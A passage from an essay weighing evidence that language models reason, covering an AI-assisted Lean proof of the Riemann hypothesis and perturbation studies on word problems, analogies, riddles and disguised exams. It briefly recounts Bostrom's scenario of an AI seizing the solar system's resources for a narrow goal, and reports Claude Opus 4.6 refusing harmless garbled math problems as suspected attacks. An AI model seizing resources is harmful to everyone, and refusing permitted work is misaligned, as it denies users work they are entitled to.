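People also dispute where the idea came from. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. If the method came from people, the proof is still good evidence that the agents could carry out a long technical argument, but weaker evidence that they could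 find their own approach.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In this version, the number of primes up to *n* differs by no more than roughly √*n* from the number expected if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general statement. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them.

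Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four the day after Alpöge's release:

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?** The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
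2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem and Mathlib's statement are identical.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in the program that checks the steps?** Such bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1 in the past, as Aaronson notes. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

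In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that was more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines, and it also passed.

Buzzard's questions show how well a test can work when it is set in advance. He published them before anyone knew of the proof, and the answers left little to dispute. Marcus, who rarely praises language models, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the release. But the questions are about whether a proof is correct, and a correct proof could come from a process that a skeptic would not call reasoning.

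### What people had said such a proof would show

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to generalize to anything that can be tested, including improving AI.

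His statement gives no names or dates for those earlier warnings. A well-known earlier book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), does connect the Riemann hypothesis with danger. Bostrom, a philosopher, imagined an AI that is given the goal of settling the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The danger in that story comes from giving a powerful machine a narrow goal, and Bostrom was not proposing that a proof would be a sign of anything.

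A sign that a system is dangerous is also different from a test of whether it reasons. Yudkowsky's concern applies fully to a system that can improve its successors by trial, error and approximate retrieval. Someone could also be persuaded that Claude reasons and still think it harmless. A skeptic who never accepted the hypothesis as a test of reasoning can therefore remain a skeptic without breaking any commitment.

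Yudkowsky's other point does apply here. Before November, he says, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. If a company publishes the problems its model solved but not the ones it failed to solve, readers can't tell how selective the list is. This is much less of a concern for a problem that people singled out long before anyone solved it.

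The proof surprised forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a date in the 2040s as recently as July and still showed 2035 just before the announcement, though some of those forecasts were probably stale. A surprising result is evidence of reasoning only if a system that reasons was more likely to produce it than one that does not. Suppose a skeptic had thought that a system that reasons had a 2% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and that one that does not reason had a 0.2% chance. The proof then has a Bayes factor of 10 and raises the skeptic's belief that the system reasons from 10% to about 53%. If both chances had been 0.2%, the proof would have been even more surprising but should not have changed the skeptic's belief.

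With the first pair of numbers, a failure would have lowered the skeptic's belief only from 10% to 9.8%. The drop should be small because every human mathematician had also failed. Solving very hard problems can provide strong evidence for the proponents, but the skeptics need easier tests for a failure to count in their favor.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. A success in mathematics fits that prediction, so it gives him little reason to change his mind about AI in medicine or business. But the prediction was only a comparison between fields. It did not imply that a model would help settle the most famous problem in number theory within two years, and Marcus does not say he expected this.

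### The part that people played

Marcus's first objection is that Claude did not find the proof alone. He says that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI, guided the work over months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge.

Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, supports this in part. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he describes a step in which the proof chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift. To handle a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced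 a result that he built on, to November 16.

Anthropic had already asked Claude to try the problem with less help. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a new related result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the work. The episode is consistent with Marcus's view that the full proof required a guide. It also shows that Claude could produce new mathematics when simply asked to attack a famous problem.

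Human guidance explains even less of what OpenAI's models did. One model produced the unit distance proof in one shot. In October OpenAI released 377 further results, and most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. A skeptic who accepts everything Marcus says about Alpöge still has to explain these results.

Even in the Riemann case, it matters what kind of help Alpöge gave. A doctoral student whose supervisor chooses the problem and suggests the method can still do a great deal of reasoning. If the supervisor also supplies every important step, the student has shown much less. As Alpöge recalls it, Claude was closer to the first student, but he is an enthusiastic co-author and works for the company that makes Claude. A complete log of the exchanges would be better evidence. For a future test, skeptics and proponents could agree beforehand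 on how much help to allow.

### Proof checkers and brute force

Marcus also objects that the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written over several years by hundreds, if not thousands, of people. Nothing comparable exists for biology or business. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

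Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the unit distance proof had relied on anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as Lean. He seemed to find the question almost nonsensical. "When humans reason, we don't use Lean," he said. The Olympiad models of 2025 also wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The objection about proof checkers is therefore a good one against some of these achievements, but not all of them.

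Whether the Riemann proof counts as evidence of reasoning depends on what the proof checker, Lean, contributed. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. A program could produce valid but pointless statements forever without getting closer to a theorem, so something has to choose which statements to try. In this case, Alpöge and Claude chose them. Lean still helps with the search, because the model can discard bad guesses and try again. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies what the model produces. On that view, the credit for a success with Lean belongs to the whole system, and a skeptic can reasonably ask how well the model does when it has to catch its own mistakes.

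The comparison with brute force is weaker. The proof's length is poor evidence that a machine ground through cases. Marcus describes the proof as 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the following Monday that the figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the text as long as he could. The real length was about 60,000 pages, much of which he thought unnecessary, and the short Lean version appeared two days after his admission. The contents also look unlike a blind search. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument appears, on very early analysis, to use the full power of modern work in two deep areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

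Deep Blue also played only chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. Given how developers train reasoning models, one would expect them to be strongest in mathematics. That limits how far anyone should generalize from these proofs, but it doesn't imply that the models fail to reason in mathematics.

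### Proofs that people cannot read

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof conveys the ideas that make the theorem true, so that other mathematicians can grasp and use them. De Toffoli and Duede say that a real solution must be both kinds of proof, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is so far only an answer. They repeated the argument after the Riemann proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

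De Toffoli and Duede's idea of proof is old, although the website that published the second essay says it offers "a radical new definition." If the idea were new, they could be accused of raising the standard just after machines had met it. *After Math* appeared ten weeks before the Riemann proof, though four days after OpenAI's announcement, and it cites a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians want understanding from a proof. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), by De Toffoli and Claudio Fontanari, explores the view that rigor is what lets the relevant audience grasp how an argument supports its conclusion. In one of its examples, the geometer Federigo Enriques could not supply the details of an argument and so failed to convince his colleague Fabio Conforto.

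The rival definition of proof is even older. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, traces it in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) to David Hilbert, who about a century ago defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Nesterov says mathematicians adopted this as their official definition but never wrote their papers that way. They could leave the conflict between the two definitions unresolved because, as De Toffoli and Duede point out, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas behind it.

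The objection also passes the test from the history of chess and the Winograd schemas, because it doesn't depend on a machine having succeeded. It would apply equally to a person who published 17 million lines of Lean without an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede apply a matching standard to people whose arguments are inspiring but incomplete, citing a 1993 complaint that Thurston's proofs of a major theorem were too incomplete and could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

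De Toffoli and Duede's standard is reasonable for mathematics, but it is not a criterion of reasoning, because a person can reason correctly and explain it terribly. Their historical remark is more relevant. If nobody could write a long formal proof without grasping its ideas, such a proof was excellent evidence that its author had grasped them. They argue that AI has broken this connection, and that formal proofs can now "float free from any intelligible proof".

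Mathematicians can find out whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea that they can use elsewhere. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a readable guide, with help from three AI models. By November 22 it ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. If readers eventually find a new idea, the remaining question will be whether Alpöge or Claude supplied it. If they find only an enormous tangle of known results, Marcus's remark that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts will look perceptive. Tao expects that understanding the proof will take some time, so skeptics and proponents can still write down their predictions.

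The objection applies to only some of the year's results. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao also noted a human-readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it with heavy AI assistance.

### What an open problem rules out

The simplest skeptical explanation of a correct answer is that the model saw it in training. A correct answer to a problem nobody had solved rules this out, so unsolved problems are the best control for contamination. When experimenters write new test problems instead, similar ones may already be online with solutions.

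The argument depends on nobody having had a solution in private. Buckmaster's allegation against OpenAI concerns a method, not a finished proof, but it shows how unpublished work can complicate that assumption. Another possible source is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted on the day of Alpöge's release. Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach, and readers reported problems in it within hours, so it could hardly have supplied the solution.

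The argument does not refute Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", because he never claimed that models only copy whole solutions. He thinks they absorb examples of what reasoning steps look like and stitch together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. New proofs by people also combine known steps, often from distant fields. A skeptic who says that a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was stitched together would therefore need to say what kind of proof could not have been. Without such a limit, approximate retrieval is compatible with every proof a machine could produce.

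Solving an open problem also reveals little about how reliable a system is. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand independent attempts. In 10,000 attempts it is almost certain (99.995%) to succeed at least once, and a proof checker will pick out the success. The public would then see a valid proof but not the 99.9% of attempts that fail. OpenAI's 10,000 agents may not have worked this way, and a success on a single attempt is harder to explain like this. To measure reliability, an experimenter has to count the failures too, preferably on problems easy enough that a person who understood the method would almost never get them wrong.

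A finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Two systems could reach the same proof, one by inferring each step from the last and the other by generating candidates until a checker accepted one. OpenAI's tidied summary doesn't establish which of these happened in the unit distance case, and Alpöge's few pages of recollections don't establish it for the Riemann proof. He says he knows least about the parts Claude handled best.

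## Experiments that alter familiar problems

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes one feature of a familiar problem, without making it harder, and checks whether a model's answers get worse. Oscar Pfungst used the same logic with the horse Clever Hans when he hid the questioner's face, which left the sums unchanged but removed the horse's cues. A good perturbation stops a particular shortcut from working but makes no difference to a reasoner.

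Mitchell's case for borrowing such controls also draws on research with infants, who can't say how they reached an answer. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a shape struggling up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, as if they had judged the two by their behavior. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber also bounced when it reached the top. In 2012 they made it bounce at the bottom instead, and infants reached for the character that had pushed it down. Hamlin's group disputed the explanation that infants simply like bouncing, but the two groups were now arguing about a specific rival hypothesis. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may be wrong, so tests of these models need the same controls.

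In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

### Word problems, number bases and disguised blocks

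The kiwi problem was part of a larger experiment, run mostly by researchers at Apple. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, which they ran on 25 models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. GPT-4o's scores were negligibly lower on the new questions than on the originals. The drop was larger for several small models, whose training data may have included the originals.

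Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread of scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores, for example, were more than 12 percentage points apart. But chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

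The irrelevant remarks are better evidence. They lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65% for the small Phi-3-mini and by a significant amount even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored a remark of this kind did not help. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This makes it less likely that the models simply took the small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, as a sensible reader might, since school problems rarely include pointless facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The evidence supports that for the models of 2024, though the study did not test schoolchildren on the problems.

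Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a task instead of its details. One of their 11 tasks was addition in an unfamiliar number base, which Mitchell had given as an example of what a reasoner can learn. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, which has no digit above 8, the same sum is 100, but the solver still adds each column and carries. Other tasks involved chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

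A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question that depends on the rule, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did consistently worse under the new rules. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 also did consistently worse, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

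The models also added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so frequency in the training text explains that order better than difficulty does. But the models usually beat chance under the new rules, and those that did better on the ordinary task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

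Kambhampati's group changed a problem's vocabulary without changing its rules. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle for planning software, the solver moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement of stacks to another. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same actions have unrelated names such as "attack" and "feast". A conventional planning program does equally well on both because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

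In September 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model solved just over 60% of the plain puzzles, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, which the researchers called a "quantum improvement". The drop shows that familiar words still helped o1-preview, but it can't have solved half of the disguised puzzles by matching familiar words. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that disguised names still lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on planning problems, though less than for earlier models.

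### The letter-string dispute

In a letter-string analogy, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles to study how people make analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles involved six kinds of change:

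- extending a sequence
- replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet
- replacing the first letter with the one before it
- removing a repeated letter
- correcting a wrong letter
- sorting

GPT-3 did better than the students overall, and the same kinds of puzzle tended to be difficult for both. It also did well on word analogies, on stories with matching plots and on three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. The grids were invented for the study, so they could not have been in its training data. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired, without direct training, a general ability to solve analogy problems.

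The alphabet, however, is among the most familiar sequences in training text. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) scrambled it and printed the new order, beginning *x y l k w b*, at the top of each problem. They also made the puzzles depend on jumps of two letters instead of one. They reasoned that if GPT-3 had the general ability, it should do about as well as before.

Hodel and West showed Webb their GPT-3 results before they tested any people. Webb objected, predicting that people would also find the altered puzzles much harder, but the 121 University of Washington students who took part did about as well on them as on the originals. For four of the six kinds of altered puzzle, GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten. Its accuracy held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the string already contains every letter of the answer.

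In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave analogy puzzles to three GPT models and about 260 people, altering the alphabet by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing it with a list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. Yet GPT-4 was right every time when asked which letter came next in an altered alphabet. The gap narrowed on harder puzzles because people also did badly. With three added complications, such as a reversed string, people scored 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

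Lewis and Mitchell had circulated early results in February 2024, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in April with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They accepted that the scores were low but offered another explanation. To work with a scrambled alphabet, they argued, the solver has to know each letter's position in it, and language models are bad at counting. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, but did not tell it to do so. It typically wrote code to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule and applied it. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code, and much worse when it couldn't.

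However, the human level was not very high. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. It failed nine out of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a jump of two letters, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the jump. Many of its other errors followed a valid rule that the scoring did not accept. For instance, if an example sorts a string by swapping its second and fourth letters, a solver might swap the same positions in the next string, whether or not that sorts it. Such answers made up 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

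In their full paper that November, Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver can find the letter after *b* using only the printed alphabet and the idea of a next letter, without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They added that code had helped most on puzzles that are easy to convert to arithmetic, and that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the letter puzzles so that solving them would not involve arithmetic.

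By then each group had its own explanation of the same low scores. Hodel and West argued that GPT-3 had succeeded only where its training text made the puzzles familiar. Webb and colleagues argued that drawing analogies and counting are separate skills, and that the code had supplied the ability to count. Lewis and Mitchell argued that a solver that has to turn letters into numbers lacks the general concept the puzzles were meant to test.

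GPT-4 perfectly answered direct questions about the next letter in a new alphabet. It could therefore find neighbors without code, which is evidence against the counting explanation, at least for jumps of one letter. The result is also evidence against the claim that GPT-4 had no grasp of "next" in a new alphabet, though it often failed to apply the idea as one step of an analogy. An easy way to test the counting explanation would be to print each letter's position beside it. If counting is the obstacle, the scores should recover without any code.

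Some newer models succeed where GPT-4 failed. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet puzzles each, using the problem set from Webb's reply. As far as their description shows, the models had no code tool. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the puzzles with one-letter jumps and 97% of those with two-letter jumps. Kimi K3 solved 91% and 85%, but GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%. People in the study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on two-letter jumps. A skeptic who counted GPT-3's failure as evidence against reasoning should count GPT-5.4's success as evidence for it, or offer another explanation for that success.

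### Riddles without a trick and exams in disguise

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made small changes that alter the answer but leave the problem looking like one the model knows. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation, but a solver that relies on resemblance to the original will still explain it with the horse.

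The researchers wrote 30 such pairs. They put each riddle to nine models ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles apiece.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. To test whether memorization caused these errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is some of the clearest evidence for the skeptics' account, because it connects particular wrong answers to particular memorized riddles.

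Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models don't yet choose their strategy flexibly, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only ten points, doesn't fit that conclusion well. They ran every model with extended reasoning switched off and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the human participants had no time limit. The results therefore show what these models do when they answer at once, but give little evidence of whether they would notice that the trick is missing if they worked through the riddle first.

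In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) left the models' reasoning enabled. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways. For example, they spelled each word backward, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every disguise except one, which only added pairs of "not".

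GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The accuracy of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell much further, by 47% for one Qwen3 model and 53% for the small Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the garbled text as an attack. Because a refusal is not a reasoning error, the averages alone would wrongly suggest that Claude reasoned about as poorly as Nemotron.

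The open models' failures are hard to interpret. Language models process tokens, not letters, so backward spelling is unusually hard for them, and a model that can't recover the text can't attempt the mathematics. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the contest problems were already public and the disguise doesn't change their answers. A model that recovered enough of a problem to recognize it might remember the answer. Memory is a less plausible explanation for a good score on the altered riddles, where the original answer is usually wrong.

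### When people stumble too

Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule, but they tested no people. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't perform so differently when only the names change, but they didn't test any students either. Wu and colleagues are more cautious and only hypothesize that people would cope with new rules given enough time.

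Such assumptions are risky because irrelevant changes affect people too. Lewis and Mitchell measured this effect by altering the letter strings, Webb's digit grids, and a set of questions about which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third.

| Change | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cell anywhere in the grid, not always bottom right | 81% → 48% | 72% → 77% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 81% → 79% | 72% → 70% |
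| Correct story listed second, not first | 100% → 72% | 78% → 78% |
| Correct story reworded | 86% → 72% | 78% → 70% |

Moving the missing cell greatly lowered GPT-4's scores but not people's, which is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on the usual layout. The reworded stories are much weaker evidence, because people's scores also fell, by eight points, and GPT-4's larger drop amounts to five answers out of 36. Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Without the human scores, the two results would have looked like the same kind of failure.

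### When the altered problems leak

Once researchers publish an altered problem, it can end up in the next model's training data. Hodel and West's scrambled puzzles were online before December 2023, when the training data ended for the version of GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues used. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test in which GPT-4 could use code, this time with a newly scrambled alphabet. They also repeated the test without code on an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023. The scores hardly changed in either case, so leaked answers did not explain them.

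Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet and report no such check. The problem set had been public since 2024, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may be partly due to familiarity with it. Fascendini and colleagues print all 30 riddle pairs with their answers, so a future model's success on those pairs will be weaker evidence of reasoning.

Anyone can fill the GSM-Symbolic templates with new numbers, but this solves only part of the problem. A developer could still train a model on thousands of word problems with irrelevant remarks until it learns to ignore them. This isn't necessarily cheating, since students also learn from trick questions. But to find out whether the model has learned something general, the experimenter needs a kind of change that the training did not include.

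### What the experimenters committed themselves to

None of the papers on word problems, number bases, letter strings, riddles or disguised exams specifies in advance how large a drop would count against reasoning. Wu and colleagues expected "comparable performance" from a model with a general procedure. Lewis and Mitchell wrote that a robust reasoner's performance should not fall "substantially". Fascendini and colleagues preregistered their analysis but did not set a threshold. They later found that their planned scoring rejected some valid answers, so they reported results under both that scoring and a more lenient one. Both showed the same pattern.

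The papers are even vaguer about what a pass would show. Hodel and West require proof that neither the problems nor variations of them were in the training data, which they say is nearly impossible to get. They also deny that comparing models with people can support or refute the kind of reasoning Webb claimed. No score could satisfy those conditions. Long and colleagues report a score of 99% but still warn against treating a strong score as evidence of general reasoning ability. That caution is reasonable for one type of puzzle, but a test that counts only when models fail can't persuade a proponent.

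In a remark to MIT Technology Review that Hodel and West quote, Webb said that if the test problems were in the training data, "we really can't conclude much of anything". Webb also made a prediction about people that was publicly shown to be wrong. The counting explanation came only after GPT-3 failed, but Webb and colleagues ran a test that could have disproved it.

A usable commitment can be simple. Lewis and Mitchell could have said beforehand that a model fails if its score falls at least ten points further than people's. GPT-4 would then have failed on the moved cell, by 39 points, and on the order of the stories, by 28. It would have passed on the symbols and on the reworded stories, where the difference was about five points.

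## Experiments with longer problems and unfamiliar combinations

Someone who knows how to add three-digit numbers can add ten-digit ones, perhaps with more mistakes, and someone who learns a new verb can combine it with every adverb they already know. A procedure works on longer problems and new combinations of familiar parts, which a stock of remembered examples may not cover. Altered riddles and word problems mostly test whether a model depends on how a problem looks. Researchers can also give it problems that are longer than those in its training, or that combine familiar parts in new ways, to check whether it has learned only certain sizes or combinations. They call success on such problems out-of-distribution generalization.

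### Criteria from before language models

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This follows if the mind stores sentences as structures with slots, because either noun fits either slot. A neural network might learn one sentence without the other, so they thought that even a network that happened to learn both would not explain why people always can. If the network learned both by building slots, they would call it a mere implementation of the older theory that the mind uses such structures. No test score could therefore refute their argument, but later researchers took an idea for a test from it.

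In the late 1990s Gary Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks could copy even numbers they had not seen before, but when he gave them 1111 they produced 1110. In this type of network a separate unit produces each digit, and the unit for the last digit had learned to produce only 0. People who see a few of the same examples assume that the rule is to copy. The examples fit "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" equally well, so 1110 was not a logical error, but the networks lacked the human preference for a rule that treats every position alike. Marcus took the result as a sign that such networks cannot represent a variable, which is a claim about their inner mechanism.

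In a larger test in 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample of all possible commands, the best networks got more than 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the word "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in every kind of phrase. These networks got about 1% of phrases like "jump twice" right. Networks trained on short sequences of actions got at most about a fifth of the longer ones right.

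Five years later the same two researchers published a positive result in *Nature*. They had switched to a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the more important change was in the training. Each word had one fixed meaning in the 2018 experiments, so a network could do well by memorizing how each phrase translated. The 2023 network was trained on about 100,000 episodes, each with a new miniature language whose word meanings it had to infer from a few examples. It then interpreted new combinations of made-up words about as accurately as people did, at roughly 80%, and solved the old "jump" test almost perfectly. It still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

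Lake and Baroni, who had set the test themselves, presented this result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. People who set a test are rarely the ones who report that a machine has passed it. But the network learned to combine words by practicing that skill in training, and the practice did not help it with longer problems.

### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers outside the companies don't know exactly what is in a commercial model's training data, so they can't be sure that a test problem isn't in it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem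 required two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate string before its answer.

Zhao and colleagues' models got the whole chain right every time on pairs of operations that had appeared in training. When the models were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. In some of these tests the intermediate step was always correct but the answer was almost always wrong. In another test, the models had been trained on the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They always gave the right answer but wrote the wrong steps. The order makes no difference to the final string, so they had evidently applied the operations in the order used in training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters.

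Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern throughout. They found similar trends when they further trained two larger existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the letter strings. Size alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss results from toy models, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

The objection is stronger when applied to the variety of the training. Seeing three combinations of two operations gives a model little evidence that operations combine freely. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had only about 1.4 million parameters, fewer than some of these models, but it learned to combine words after training on thousands of miniature languages. Commercial models are trained on far more varied data than the models in either study. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned a previously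 unseen pair when it made up just 0.015% of the extra training data.

They suggest that success depends on the distance between the training data and the test, and support this with a theorem. But the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, and that limit rises with the distance, so a model could still be perfect at any distance. As they acknowledge, the training data of commercial models is secret, so a skeptic could explain any success by saying that the problem must have been close to the training data. Testing the hypothesis on such a model would require estimating the distance before seeing the score.

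### The Illusion of Thinking

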